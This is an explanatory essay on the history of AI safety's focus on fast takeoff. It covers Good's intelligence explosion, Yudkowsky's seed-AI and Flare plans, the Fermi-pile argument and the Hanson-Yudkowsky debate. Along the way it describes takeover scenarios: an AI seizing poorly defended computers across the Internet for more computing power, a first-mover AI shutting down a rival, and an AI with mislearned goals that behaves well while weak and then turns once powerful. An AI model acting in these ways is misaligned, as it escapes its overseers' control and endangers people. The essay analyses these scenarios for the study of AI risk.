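# The early AI safety focus on fast takeoff, and what gradual language-model progress did to it

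## What takeoff means and two reasons for preparing for a scenario

From about 2000 to the late 2010s, much of the work on AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, prepared for one scenario. In its typical form, as *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) describes it, a small team builds a system that improves itself from unimpressive to far beyond human ability within days, weeks or maybe months, using very little computing power. The best-known advocate of this view was Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI theorist. Instead, large companies spent heavily to build a series of language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text, and each generation was somewhat better than the one before.

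Takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it, usually called superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Takeoff is different from timelines, the number of years until advanced AI arrives. For example, someone can expect AI to reach human level in 2090 and then become superintelligent within hours.

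### How long, how smooth and how far ahead

Bostrom gave the best-known classification of takeoff speeds in *Superintelligence* (2014). A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. The length mattered to him because it limits how people can respond. They have time to adapt over decades, but over a few hours they can do nothing new and must rely on preparations already in place ("Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost"). According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the chapter on takeoff speed, Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he did not exclude a slow one. The guide's writer did not think the argument held.

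Other writers use the same terms for different lengths of time. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a chapter in an AI safety textbook from a French research centre, applies "slow" to a takeoff of months or years, which is Bostrom's moderate class. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defined slow takeoff in 2018 by the growth of the world economy rather than by calendar time. "Slow takeoff" can therefore mean eighteen months or a century, depending on the writer. In the wider debate, a fast takeoff, also called a hard takeoff or "foom", lasts minutes to months, which covers Bostrom's fast class and the shorter end of his moderate one. In a gradual takeoff, also called "slow", "soft" or "continuous", slightly weaker systems have already changed the world before the strongest appear.

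How long a takeoff lasts is separate from whether it contains a jump, or discontinuity, meaning a rise in capability well above the earlier trend. Progress can be very quick without one. Matthew Barnett's *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019) gives the example of generative adversarial networks, a type of image-making program. In 2014 they produced poor black-and-white pictures of faces, and by late 2018 they produced nearly photorealistic ones. No single project leapt ahead in those years, and each paper made minor improvements on the last and used more computing power.

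*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an essay from February 2020, describes two kinds of case in which progress jumps. In one, hardly anybody is working on the problem, so a small group can make several breakthroughs in quick succession, as the Wright brothers did with aircraft. In the other, the technology does not work at all until every part is in place. A fission bomb with one essential part missing, for example, produces no nuclear explosion. Most technologies fit neither case and improve gradually. Early guns were worse than crossbows, and the arquebus, the musket and the rifle each improved on what came before.

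The essay argues that AI probably doesn't fit the Wright brothers' case, because a slightly worse version of a hugely valuable machine would also be worth a lot of money, so somebody would probably have built it already. AI would be more like the bomb if general intelligence has a threshold, below which a system that tries to improve itself stalls and above which it keeps improving. A jump would then be likely. The essay finds no clear reason to expect such a threshold, but adds that the question is hard to judge before anyone knows how such a machine will work.

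Another question is who ends up in front. In the extreme case, one project or one AI gains a lead large enough to dominate the world, which Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. Either a jump or steady progress could produce such a lead. Barnett gives the example of the rifle. Sharpshooting improved a little each decade, yet the nations rich enough to make rifles still held a great advantage over those that could not. The 2020 essay quotes a scenario in which the leading AI company starts a year ahead of its nearest rival and sees the lead shrink to six months. By then AI has sped up research so much that six months of progress equals 15 to 150 years at the pace of the Industrial Revolution. The figures are guesses, and the scenario assumes the leader keeps its discoveries to itself. If rivals can copy a new method within weeks, even a jump may not keep anyone far ahead for long.

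The answers are related. A short takeoff gives rivals less time to catch up, as CeSIA notes, and a large jump usually makes takeoff short. But showing that progress is smooth does not establish that it will be slow or that power will stay spread out.

### Good's argument and the self-improving machine

The scenario in early safety work was a short takeoff that included a jump and left one project in front. A single mechanism was supposed to cause all three, and its standard source is a 1965 paper by I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked in Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War.

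Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind. He said the first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Quotations often omit this proviso, including the one in the *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), even though MIRI's main concern was keeping such a machine safe. MIRI was founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence.

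The idea is older than the paper. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser (2012) reports that Good described the explosion in 1959, before he had named it, and that Turing predicted in 1951 that thinking machines "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". In the passages that organism.earth has collected, Good holds that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, so he was not mainly sounding an alarm. He also thinks it more probable than not that somebody will build one within the twentieth century.

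Good's argument gives a reason to think that better machines would lead to still better ones, but it doesn't specify how long each round would take or whether each improvement would be easier or harder to find than the last. It also starts with a machine already far more intelligent than any human and leaves open what the world would look like by then. Barnett fills that gap with the gradualist view that an almost ultraintelligent machine will come first, so the ultraintelligent one will have only a modest advantage over humanity and its existing machines combined.

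Recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion are different things, though people often swap the terms. Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which an AI's improvements to itself make it better at making further improvements. An intelligence explosion is the rapid rise in ability that such a loop would cause if each step made the next one easier or larger. A loop can also be too weak to matter much. *Superintelligence 6* gives a hypothetical example in which Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster to use, and its staff spend 0.5 per cent of their working hours searching. The company saves 0.05 per cent of its work time, so its next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast, which is too small a change for anyone to notice. Bostrom calls the point where the loop starts to dominate "crossover". Beyond it, the system's own work drives most of its improvement, rather than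 the work of outsiders.

A seed AI is a first AI, possibly weaker than a human, designed to reach that point by understanding and improving its own design. Yudkowsky coined the term in 1998. Accounts differ on how capable the seed must be. In MIRI's account, it can start improving itself without first reaching human-level general intelligence. But in 2017 Yudkowsky accepted a critic's description of a seed AI that starts slightly above human level as "more or less" what he had meant. MIRI's version would be much easier to build, because its builders would not have to reproduce a human mind. They would only need a program good enough at improving programs, which a small team might hope to find.

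The Singularity Institute suspected that AI was "primarily a software problem that will require new insight", and that faster computers alone would not solve it. On that view, the first general AI would have a new basic design, rather than being a larger version of a known system. A few people can have an insight like that, and have it suddenly. The belief that AI needed a new idea therefore supported the belief that whoever had the idea first might gain all the power.

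### Language models and scaling

A language model is a program that predicts text. It uses a neural network, a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values called parameters. During training, the network receives passages from books, websites and computer code and predicts the next word or piece of a word in each. An automatic procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right answer more likely next time. After trillions of these predictions, the network has learned grammar, many facts and some ability to reason, because these help it predict text. Further training turns it into an assistant that answers questions or writes software.

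Scaling means improving such a model by using more computing power, data and parameters, with largely the same method. The usual examples are OpenAI's GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4, released between 2019 and 2023. Each was a significant advance, but CeSIA considers none of them completely surprising, given the larger scale and better training techniques. Scaling differs from the seed-AI picture in nearly every way. The improvements in these models came from people and the money they spent, rather than from a program rewriting its own code. The main requirement was a large number of chips, which a small team in a basement does not have.

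None of this disproves a fast takeoff, because takeoff as defined above begins at roughly human ability, and the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4 took place below that level. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes Christiano, the leading advocate of the gradual view, who thought people in AI safety roughly agreed that progress would be very quick once human-level AI existed and disagreed mainly about what would happen before then. He expected the world to have changed a great deal by that point. Gradual progress up to human level is therefore strong evidence against a single project surprising an unprepared world, but much weaker evidence against the possibility of rapid progress afterward.

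### Likely, or worth preparing for anyway

Schools hold fire drills even though teachers don't expect a fire this term, because if one breaks out there will be no time to work out who leaves by which door, and ten minutes of practice may save lives. Rain on sports day is far more likely, but schools do almost nothing to prepare for it because staff can move everyone indoors when it starts.

A scenario can be worth preparing for because it is probable or because work on it has high leverage, meaning that a little extra work would greatly improve the outcome if the scenario happens. A safety researcher in 2005 might have studied fast takeoff because she thought it was the most likely future. A colleague might have given it a one in ten chance and studied it anyway because a fast takeoff leaves no time to prepare once it has begun, whereas in a gradual one many other people would see the trouble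 coming and work on it. Barnett writes that if an AI suddenly becomes far more capable than everything around it, its makers have to get its values right the first time. If progress is continuous, people can deal with problems as they arise, and a failure may look more like a bad product launch, such as that of Windows Vista.

*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, makes the same distinction for timelines. It considers how much good a given effort would do if AI automated all AI research by 2027, 2035 or 2045, not how likely each date is. Some people hold that the earliest date offers the most leverage because fewer people are working on that case and the danger of AI seizing control is greater. Forethought replies that later dates leave more time for money and understanding to grow. For preventing an AI takeover, Forethought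 thinks it plausible that researchers who can start at once should focus on 2027, while 2035 looks better for funders. Leverage thus depends on who is doing the work and what they can contribute, and estimates of it can be as wrong as estimates of probability.

A scenario's failure to arrive affects the two reasons differently. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine before 2001, and that forecast was wrong. A speaker in *Jim Babcock's Mainline Doom Scenario*, whom Yudkowsky's arguments had convinced by 2007, remembers expecting that runaway self-improvement would probably begin less than a year after an AI passed a reasonable Turing test (holding a conversation that people cannot tell from a human one). This is also a forecast, and because it has a time limit, events can count against it.

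A hedge needs a different test, based on how likely a sensible person would have thought the event at the time, how much effort the preparation took, and how much good it would have done. The school that drilled all year and had no fire made no mistake, provided that a fire was a real possibility and the drills took little time. But a school hedges badly if it practises for fire every morning and ignores a rising river, or if its drill leads to a locked door. For AI safety, this means asking what else the researchers could have worked on and whether their work would have helped in a fast takeoff.

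It also means trusting the odds people wrote down beforehand more than their later memories. Once a forecast has failed, people may be tempted to call it a hedge, and those who made it may sincerely remember it that way.

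## Plans for a self-improving seed AI, 1998–2007

Yudkowsky worked in public, on web pages and mailing lists, so he wrote down many of his expectations early. In September 1998, aged 18, he announced *Coding a Transhuman AI*, a half-finished document already as long as a short book (Yudkowsky, 1998). One of its alternative titles was "How to Build a Power in 3 Easy Steps and 35 Hard Steps", where "Power" meant a godlike superintelligence. An hour later he posted a companion essay, *Singularity Analysis*, on whether human-level AI implies superhuman AI. In it he replied to the economist Robin Hanson, with whom he would argue the question at length in 2008.

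In a 1999 message, Yudkowsky wrote that he expected a seed AI to keep rewriting its source code and overall design until it either reached the limits of its hardware or became smart enough to invent nanotechnology, machinery that builds things atom by atom.

*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) listed the technologies and efforts that would lead from the world of 2000 to a smarter-than-human intelligence. The method was a seed AI that would improve itself until it could "decide what to do next", and human planning stopped at that point. Yudkowsky reduced the planned preparations over time. When a reader asked in June 1999 whether he had started building, he replied that he first had to make sure there was an Internet capable of running the AI and a programming community capable of writing it (Yudkowsky, 1999). After July 2000, the plan came down to three stages of a seed AI, which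 a private team at the Singularity Institute would build. Later writers called this sort of arrangement a "brain in a box in a basement".

### A mind in five levels

In May 2000, Yudkowsky (2000) announced a new version of *Coding a Transhuman AI* with the words "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." The institute developed the design further in *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, and Yudkowsky (2002) presented the academic version in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*.

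He held that intelligence has no single underlying principle. It is a "supersystem" of specialised parts that depend on one another, much as a body depends on its heart. Take the heart out and you don't get a slightly less efficient human. He described five levels, each resting on the one below:

- code, the ordinary programming at the bottom;
- sensory modalities, such as vision, which turn raw data into something a mind can work with;
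- concepts, general ideas drawn from experience;
- thoughts, which combine concepts for one occasion;
- deliberation, a chain of thoughts that adds up to a plan or an explanation.

A person working out how to drive home is deliberating. One of their thoughts may be that the bridge is closed, which combines the concepts "bridge" and "closed". The concept of a bridge comes from having seen bridges. All of this runs on neurons, where an AI would use code.

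Building a machine with so many necessary parts would seem to require a very large organisation, and the institute was tiny. Yudkowsky's answer was that the builders needed only a crude version of each part. Evolution cannot plan, so our ancestors acquired elaborate brains first and general intelligence last. Human designers can look ahead and change several parts at once, so they can start with a "complete but imbecilic mind" and use its intelligence, however feeble, as a tool for building the rest.

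The expectation of sudden success rests largely on this step. If a crude mind can do useful work on its own design, people have less to build, and a few of them may manage it. If it can't, people must build nearly everything themselves, and the outcome depends on how many of them there are and how much they can spend. Yudkowsky (1999) was optimistic because an AI would be "native" to code in a way that no unenhanced human can be. People evolved to see shapes and faces effortlessly, but they have to puzzle out a program line by line. An AI with a built-in sense for code might therefore program far better than its general intelligence would suggest. That is plausible for catching errors or speeding up a routine. But redesigning a mind also requires some idea of what each part is for and whether a change would improve the whole, which a sense for code doesn't provide by itself.

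Yudkowsky had one partial precedent in EURISKO, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980. It worked by rules of thumb and could modify those rules. Yudkowsky thought its results were significant, though perhaps mildly exaggerated, and complained that later AI projects had hardly reused its methods. Even Lenat's own next project apparently did not use them.

The first practical goals were modest. In *Milestones for GISAI*, Yudkowsky (2001) wanted the parts to work in isolation and then to work together to produce a single "choreographed" thought. The programmers would have worked out every step of that thought beforehand and set up the machinery to carry it out. The self-improvement loop was supposed to transform the world, but Yudkowsky (2002) guessed that it would take only 10 per cent of the effort. He guessed that general intelligence, which nobody knew how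 to build, would take 80 per cent, and that making the AI "Friendly", his term for reliably benevolent, would take the remaining 10 per cent.

### Flare and the forecast

The institute also wanted a better programming language to build its AI in. In July 2001 it started a project called Flare, led by the programmer Dmitriy Myshkin, according to KurzweilAI's *XML-based 'Flare' programming language project launched* (2001).

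Programmers usually write a program as flat text, and the computer ignores any comments they add to explain it. The Singularity Institute (2001) described Flare as a language in which the program, its data and ideally its running state would all take the form of XML, a format that stores information as a tree of labelled items. Anyone, including another program, could attach a new label to any item without breaking what was already there. For example, a label could record the purpose of a step in a calculation or how often it had failed. The older language LISP, long popular in AI, already represented both programs and data as lists, but Flare's tree was meant to be easier to extend. Yudkowsky told KurzweilAI that Flare would let the AI examine and tinker with its own source code.

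In *Goals of Flare* (2001), the institute expected to use Flare to solve problems "that cannot realistically be solved in any other language", although the July email introducing the language, *PROJ: Flare*, said the project had not yet started. Flare might well have made rewriting a program more convenient, but a program in any language can overwrite the file that holds its code. The main obstacle to self-improvement is knowing what to write. Yudkowsky more or less granted this in August 2001, when he called Flare necessary but not "the be-all and end-all of AI". Nobody ever built a seed AI in Flare or any other language.

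Also in 2001, Yudkowsky guessed that the institute's final-stage AI would surpass human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". No seed AI took off in that period, and Ben Garfinkel later included the guess in an audit of Yudkowsky's forecasts. The guess is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's advice a year later, in *Levels of Organization*, that people should expect AI to be harder than it seems, even after they correct for its seeming too easy.

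Still, the guess is useful evidence of why Yudkowsky was preparing for a sudden takeoff at this stage. He thought one was coming and hoped his own team would start it, whereas someone hedging against an unlikely disaster doesn't usually expect to bring it about himself within the decade.

Yudkowsky later disavowed his work from before 2003, including the seed-AI designs, Flare and the 2001 forecast. MIRI also stopped naming dates. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which it published, rules out forecasting "any particular time" for self-improving AI and describes the institute's interest as finding "points of leverage" for a good outcome. The disavowal is to Yudkowsky's credit, but it doesn't change what he expected in 2001 or cover the more careful case he made in 2006.

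### The case against neural networks

Yudkowsky had two quite different objections to neural networks, and they have aged differently.

One of Yudkowsky's objections to neural networks was that they were a poor route to general intelligence. In *Levels of Organization* he accused AI researchers of "physics envy", the hope that one simple discovery would explain the mind as an equation explains the motion of the planets. He thought neural networks appealed to them partly because a network is simple to set up and works on its own, without anyone first having to build a store of complexity for it. He accepted that, given enough computing power, people could train a network on any problem where small changes lead steadily toward a solution, but he called this being generic rather than general. He also scorned the boast that early networks shared the brain's parallel architecture, and said their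 makers should at most have compared them to an earthworm's brain.

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter he drafted in 2006 for a book that Oxford University Press published in 2008. He compared early faith in layered neural networks to alchemy (Yudkowsky, 2006). The alchemist knew why he wanted gold but could not explain why his reagents should turn lead into gold rather than gold into lead. Researchers who expected backpropagation, the automatic adjustment of a network's parameters, to produce intelligence likewise could not explain how it would do so.

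Language models are layered networks trained by backpropagation, so later developments have counted against his view. His concession about computing power mattered more than the objection it qualified. It is reasonable to doubt a method when there is no theory of why it should work, but it may work anyway.

Yudkowsky's other objection concerned safety. He worried that an AI might appear to learn the right goals but actually learn different ones. The chapter illustrates this with a story, which he warns may be apocryphal, about an army that wanted a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers trained it on 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone, and it then correctly classified all 100 photographs they had held back. In the army's own tests it did no better than chance. The tank photographs had all been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny ones, so the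 network had learned to recognize the weather. Similarly, Yudkowsky argued, an AI that had learned to value smiling faces could behave perfectly while it was weak, then fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiles once it was powerful.

Yudkowsky thought neural networks were basically unsuited to Friendly AI because nobody could see how they reached their decisions. He especially feared that the field would develop mature, powerful and widely available techniques that could produce an unfriendly AI, and that researchers would have to redo thirty years of work from scratch to build a friendly one. This objection is more serious if networks are powerful than if they are weak.

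### Fermi's pile

By 2006 Yudkowsky had a more developed argument for a sudden jump in AI capability. Skeptics pointed out that AI research had always been slow, and he answered with the history of nuclear physics. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine". Nine years later a team under Enrico Fermi built the first nuclear reactor at the University of Chicago.

The important quantity was *k*, the average number of neutrons from each splitting atom that go on to split another. The reaction dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows by itself if *k* is above 1. Fermi calculated that *k* would pass 1 between the pile's 56th and 57th layers. On 2 December 1942, with the 57th in place, his team drew out the control rods a few inches at a time. The radiation repeatedly rose and levelled off, until in mid-afternoon it kept rising. At a *k* of only 1.0006, its intensity doubled every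 two minutes.

Yudkowsky applied the same arithmetic to an AI that improves itself. If each improvement leads, on average, to 0.9994 further ones, a single improvement sets off an expected chain of about 1,667 in total (1 ÷ (1 − 0.9994)). At 1.0006, the expected chain has no end. The builders might raise the average slowly and steadily, as the physicists added their bricks, and still see a huge leap as it passed 1. He thought that expecting an AI to improve slowly because the research had been slow was like judging the speed of a nuclear reaction by how long physicists took to produce it.

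This is a sound reply to the skeptics, because steady effort can have abrupt results. But it doesn't establish that self-improvement has a *k* above 1, or that *k* would stay there. In the pile, *k* depends on the materials and their arrangement, and the neutrons are interchangeable. Improvements to a mind may get harder to find once the easy ones are gone, which would make *k* fall as the chain continues. Fermi could also calculate the pile's threshold in advance, but nobody has calculated one for AI.

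One detail of the physics even counts against a very fast takeoff. For every 100 uranium atoms that split, 242 neutrons come out within a ten-thousandth of a second, and on average 1.58 more arrive about ten seconds later. These few delayed neutrons stretch the average generation to roughly a tenth of a second. Because each generation was 1.0006 times the size of the last, the intensity doubled in about 1,200 generations, or two minutes. Without the delayed neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky's point is that the pile was controllable only because of this delay. The delay also shows that a loop which needs its slow steps can go no faster than they allow. If an AI has to wait weeks for an experiment or a shipment of chips before each improvement, a *k* slightly above 1 gives a slow explosion. A fast one requires a *k* high enough for the fast steps to sustain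 the loop alone, which physicists call prompt criticality.

The chapter also gives arguments for a jump that don't depend on the self-improvement loop. Yudkowsky says the range from "village idiot" to Einstein is a small dot on the scale from amoeba to human, so an AI climbing steadily might cross it in a month or so and appear to leap. (He didn't think that exact scenario plausible, because he doubted the climb would be steady.) Natural selection put more or less steady pressure on our ancestors' brains, yet people went from caves to skyscrapers in a few tens of thousands of years. An AI might also gain a great deal of hardware by taking over the Internet.

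A promising prototype might also attract $100 million of investment and buy a thousand times as much computing power. Yudkowsky doubted that this would make it anything like a thousand times as intelligent, but he added that mere doubt was unreliable when nobody could do the calculation. This is the closest the chapter comes to discussing scaling. In general, he thought that hardware got too much attention because it is easy to chart. He believed the barrier to dangerous AI was "missing knowledge", which gave governments nothing as visible as a centrifuge plant to watch.

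### Which mistake would be worse

Yudkowsky sorts plans for dealing with the danger by how many people have to cooperate. He calls plans that need everybody unworkable, because one defector can ruin them. A plan that needs a majority, of a legislature or of the world's nations, may succeed if its backers have decades to work on it. A local plan needs only one group with enough talent and money. Raising $100 million is hard, he writes, but vastly easier than pushing through global political change.

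A local plan is enough if the first AI to cross some threshold determines the outcome for everyone. This "first-mover effect" requires that such an AI be able to wipe out humanity if it is unfriendly, and to prevent any unfriendly successor from doing so if it is friendly. In one example, a self-improving system passes the critical point and becomes superintelligent within weeks or less, before any other project gets that far. In another, the race is close. One AI solves protein folding three days before its rival and reaches nanotechnology six hours before it, which is enough time to shut the rival down.

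Yudkowsky says that he can't calculate the probability precisely, but that in his current opinion "sharp jumps in intelligence are possible, likely, and constitute the dominant probability". He gives no number, though "dominant" presumably means more than half. A forum reader who searched the chapter's 44 pages for a proper argument found only this sentence and thought it "pretty vague". The complaint is a little unfair, given the pages on Fermi, but those pages support "possible" much better than "dominant".

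Yudkowsky then considered what would happen if he was wrong about sharp jumps in AI capability. He was unwilling to claim much confidence, so he held that a strategy must not leave people worse off than before if no jump came. But he thought it a much more serious problem that strategies designed for slow-growing AI would fail catastrophically if there were a first-mover effect. He gave four reasons for worrying more about fast-growing AI. First, it is the harder technical problem. Second, an AI built to stay friendly in extreme conditions should presumably stay friendly in milder ones, just as a bridge built for trucks can carry cars, but not the reverse. Third, sharp jumps are counterintuitive, so people tend to neglect them and prefer the comforting picture of AI as a very gifted human. Fourth, he guessed that the jumps were real.

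Only that last reason is a forecast. The truck bridge is an argument for hedging, and it would have some force even for someone who thought a jump fairly unlikely. Yudkowsky mixes the two in the same way elsewhere in the 2006 chapter, saying that he assumes arbitrarily large jumps because the assumption is conservative, because it discourages people from building AI they don't understand, and because such jumps strike him as probable in the real world. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) already had a section on assumptions that were "conservative" for its purpose. So both motives were in writing before language models cast any doubt on the forecast, and he did not present the hedge as a substitute for it.

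Yudkowsky wrote that if AI made no sudden jump in capability, it should be possible to switch to a strategy of making most AIs friendly, and that the technical work done for the extreme case should still leave people better off. Both claims are weaker than they look. By his own account, a majority strategy takes decades and whole careers, so a group that turns to it only after no jump has come will start very late. Political movements need a head start, and Yudkowsky argues that researchers do too. Citing a rule that outstanding work in any field takes ten years, he urges people to start training for Friendly AI long before they are urgently needed.

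The bridge comparison also depends on slow-growing AI being the same kind of machine as fast-growing AI, only easier to handle. The work he had in mind was for an AI with a goal system that its designers understood and that would stay stable while the AI rewrote itself. If gradual progress came instead from opaque networks, which he had judged unfit for the purpose, much of that work might not apply.

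## The 2008 debate on a sudden intelligence explosion and the equations that followed

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who had earlier spent nine years as an AI researcher, thought sharp jumps were far from the dominant possibility. In 2008 he shared a blog, *Overcoming Bias*, with Yudkowsky, and they argued there about sudden intelligence explosions from June to December. They debated again in person in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. MIRI later published the posts and a transcript of the live debate as a free e-book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

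Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, that its impact would have almost no precedent, and that somebody should work on making it friendly. They disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-written program would go, without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put this at less than 1 per cent and thought Yudkowsky put it at over 10 per cent. Yudkowsky didn't correct the second figure in his reply in the e-book.

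Hanson expected fast change but doubted that it would start in one place. He estimated from the history of economic growth that the next great transition would take a few years at most, and that afterwards the world economy would double every week to every month. An economy that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year. At Jane Street he said that the main question was how local the change would be at first, rather than how fast it might eventually become.

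### Tools that improve tools

Hanson opened the November posts with an imaginary company, UberTool, that wants money from a venture capitalist. It has found tools useful for improving one another, and it plans to improve them in private, round after round, keeping the main results to itself until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince the investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance.

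The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build better tools for thinking and working, including better computer tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, years before almost anyone else had them. Engelbart had understood early how powerful computers would be and knew in some detail what the tools would look like, and his team spent years improving them. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson thought this happened because most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

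Yudkowsky called the comparison between Engelbart's mouse and a self-improving AI "flabbergasting". He saw evolution and human engineering as searches through a vast number of possible designs, and he distinguished the searcher from the designs it finds. One good design often leads to another, but the searcher hardly changes. People invented writing, science and computers with much the same brain that the first farmers had, and the mouse didn't change that brain. An AI that fully understood its own code could rewrite the searcher, and each rewrite would improve the next search. Yudkowsky thought this would break with everything since the first self-replicating molecule.

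In *Hard Takeoff*, one of the posts, Yudkowsky (2008) compared an AI's self-improvement to reinvesting interest. If the owner of a $100 bond paying 5 per cent a year spends the interest, she receives $500 over a century. If she uses it to buy more bonds, she gains about $13,000. The gain in the first case follows *y = mt*, and the growing total in the second follows *dy/dt = my*, where *t* is time and *m* sets the rate of return. Yudkowsky expected a whole chain of such feedbacks either to peter out or to "go FOOM". A soft takeoff would require returns to diminish in exactly the right way, which he thought unlikely.

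His equation does not show that a takeoff slow enough for humans to follow is unlikely. As a reader pointed out under the post, *m* can have any value, so growth can be slow, fast or anything in between. Another reader, Phil, asked how someone who declined to make quantitative predictions could rule out a takeoff of six months. Yudkowsky replied that the speeds humans can follow are a small part of all possible speeds, so one can think a takeoff is unlikely to fall in that range without predicting its exact speed. That reasoning is weaker if an AI's speed is tied to ours, and Phil said that humans would do all the early work on the AI and that it would rely on the human economy for parts for a time. The AI would therefore start at a speed humans could follow, and the question is how quickly it would exceed that speed.

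The statistician Haggstrom (2013), in *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate*, found Yudkowsky somewhat more convincing overall but thought the Engelbart objection was still open. He asked why the word processor had not caused an intelligence explosion, since researchers who write faster can design a better word processor. An obvious answer is that this loop is too weak, as in the example of Google's search engine, because writing takes perhaps 2 per cent of researchers' time. If 90 per cent of the work instead took place inside an AI's mind, infinitely fast thought would make research ten times as fast, because the remaining tenth, such as experiments and deliveries, would take as long as before. This would lead to an explosion only if the AI could keep shrinking that tenth as well. Haggstrom thought it might, but wondered why the same argument would not apply to word processors.

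Yudkowsky described how an AI could get more computing power without waiting for new chips to be built. He imagined an AI running on a thousand processors and improving so slowly that the changes it already has in mind will take fifty years. It takes over badly defended computers across the Internet, or rents a large number legally, and gets perhaps 10,000 times as much computing power. Even if this makes it improve only ten times as fast, those changes take five years instead of fifty, and every later improvement to its code runs on all the new hardware.

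### The last three changes in growth

Hanson preferred to start from ideas that economists had already tested on other cases. He counted three times in the last few million years when growth suddenly sped up and stayed faster: the arrivals of humans, farming and industry. Each time, the growth rate rose a hundredfold or more.

The innovators' advantage shrank with each change. Humans displaced their closest rivals, which could not copy them. When farming arrived, the first farmers spread into new territory, but about half of the change came from other people copying them and interbreeding with them. Edinburgh benefited somewhat from being at the start of the Industrial Revolution, but it needed a large economy around it and did not take over the world. Hanson thought the advantage shrank mainly because information had become easier to copy.

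He regarded these cases as a weak guide, and in 2008 he put the chance that the pattern would not continue roughly as before at a quarter to a half. He argued mainly from base rates. Dozens of factors that affect growth had come and gone over those millions of years, but growth had changed this much only three times. An AI's ability to redesign itself would be one more factor, so most of the burden of proof was on those who thought it would be the exception.

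Yudkowsky objected that human brains had run at the same speed throughout the recent part of this record. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, depends on engineers. If engineers thought a million times faster, he said, chips should improve faster too, and it would be odd to keep extrapolating the old trend. He is surely right that faster engineers would speed up progress. But the disagreement was about how much, and whether it would be enough for one project to overtake the world, and on this he offered only "loose, qualitative conclusions".

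Haggstrom thought Hanson had too few events to extrapolate from. The same criticism applies to Yudkowsky, who relied mainly on two earlier changes, the origin of life and the arrival of human intelligence. Yudkowsky admitted at Jane Street that he and Hanson were both more or less reasoning from one sample.

### Chimpanzees, genomes and New York

At Jane Street, Yudkowsky described the scenario he and his colleagues tended to imagine as "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he had borrowed from someone else. In this scenario, which was essentially the old seed-AI plan, a small team much like the ones then trying to build general AI combines a few deep insights of its own with published ones and sets off an intelligence explosion from its basement.

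Hanson compared a sudden intelligence explosion to a James Bond villain inventing a whole arsenal on a private island. A machine that started out knowing almost nothing would outcompete everyone else combined within weeks. He argued that this could happen only if a few insights into a mind's architecture, or basic design, mattered more than an enormous amount of content, meaning the facts, skills and routines the mind had accumulated.

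Yudkowsky's main evidence that architecture could matter so much was the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Their ancestors separated about five million years ago, which he considered too little time for evolution to build much complex new machinery. Brain scans show almost exactly the same areas in both species, though some are larger in humans. A human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, yet chimpanzees do no science, and four of them cannot replace one human. A small change to an existing design therefore seems to have produced a huge change in ability. Yudkowsky expected one AI project to cross a similar threshold before its rivals.

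Hanson thought the important change was culture. Language let humans pass on what they learned, so knowledge piled up over generations instead of dying with its owner. Culture does little good until there is enough of it to build on, which could explain a threshold without any great improvement in the brain. He added that chimpanzees are useless at work largely because they won't take orders, like most animals. Yudkowsky asked whether tame ones would make good scientists. Hanson said that many jobs in a laboratory don't require much intelligence, and Yudkowsky suggested that they could be journal editors. (A member of the audience was married to one.)

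Hanson's reply about obedience is weak, because there is no reason to think that a cooperative chimpanzee could discover calculus. His reply about culture is much stronger, because a human who grew up alone in a forest would not outcompete civilization, however good her brain. But Yudkowsky could accept this and still worry, because an AI that could understand human writing could download the culture our ancestors took many thousands of years to accumulate. The chimpanzee case doesn't show that only one project would cross the threshold. As the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) observes, no child in the human line was vastly more intelligent than its parents, so a series of AI projects might cross in small steps and close together. Yudkowsky had said in 2008 that the evidence only "lightly suggests" a threshold, and Paul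 Christiano later answered that evolution, unlike AI developers, had not been trying to make chimpanzees useful.

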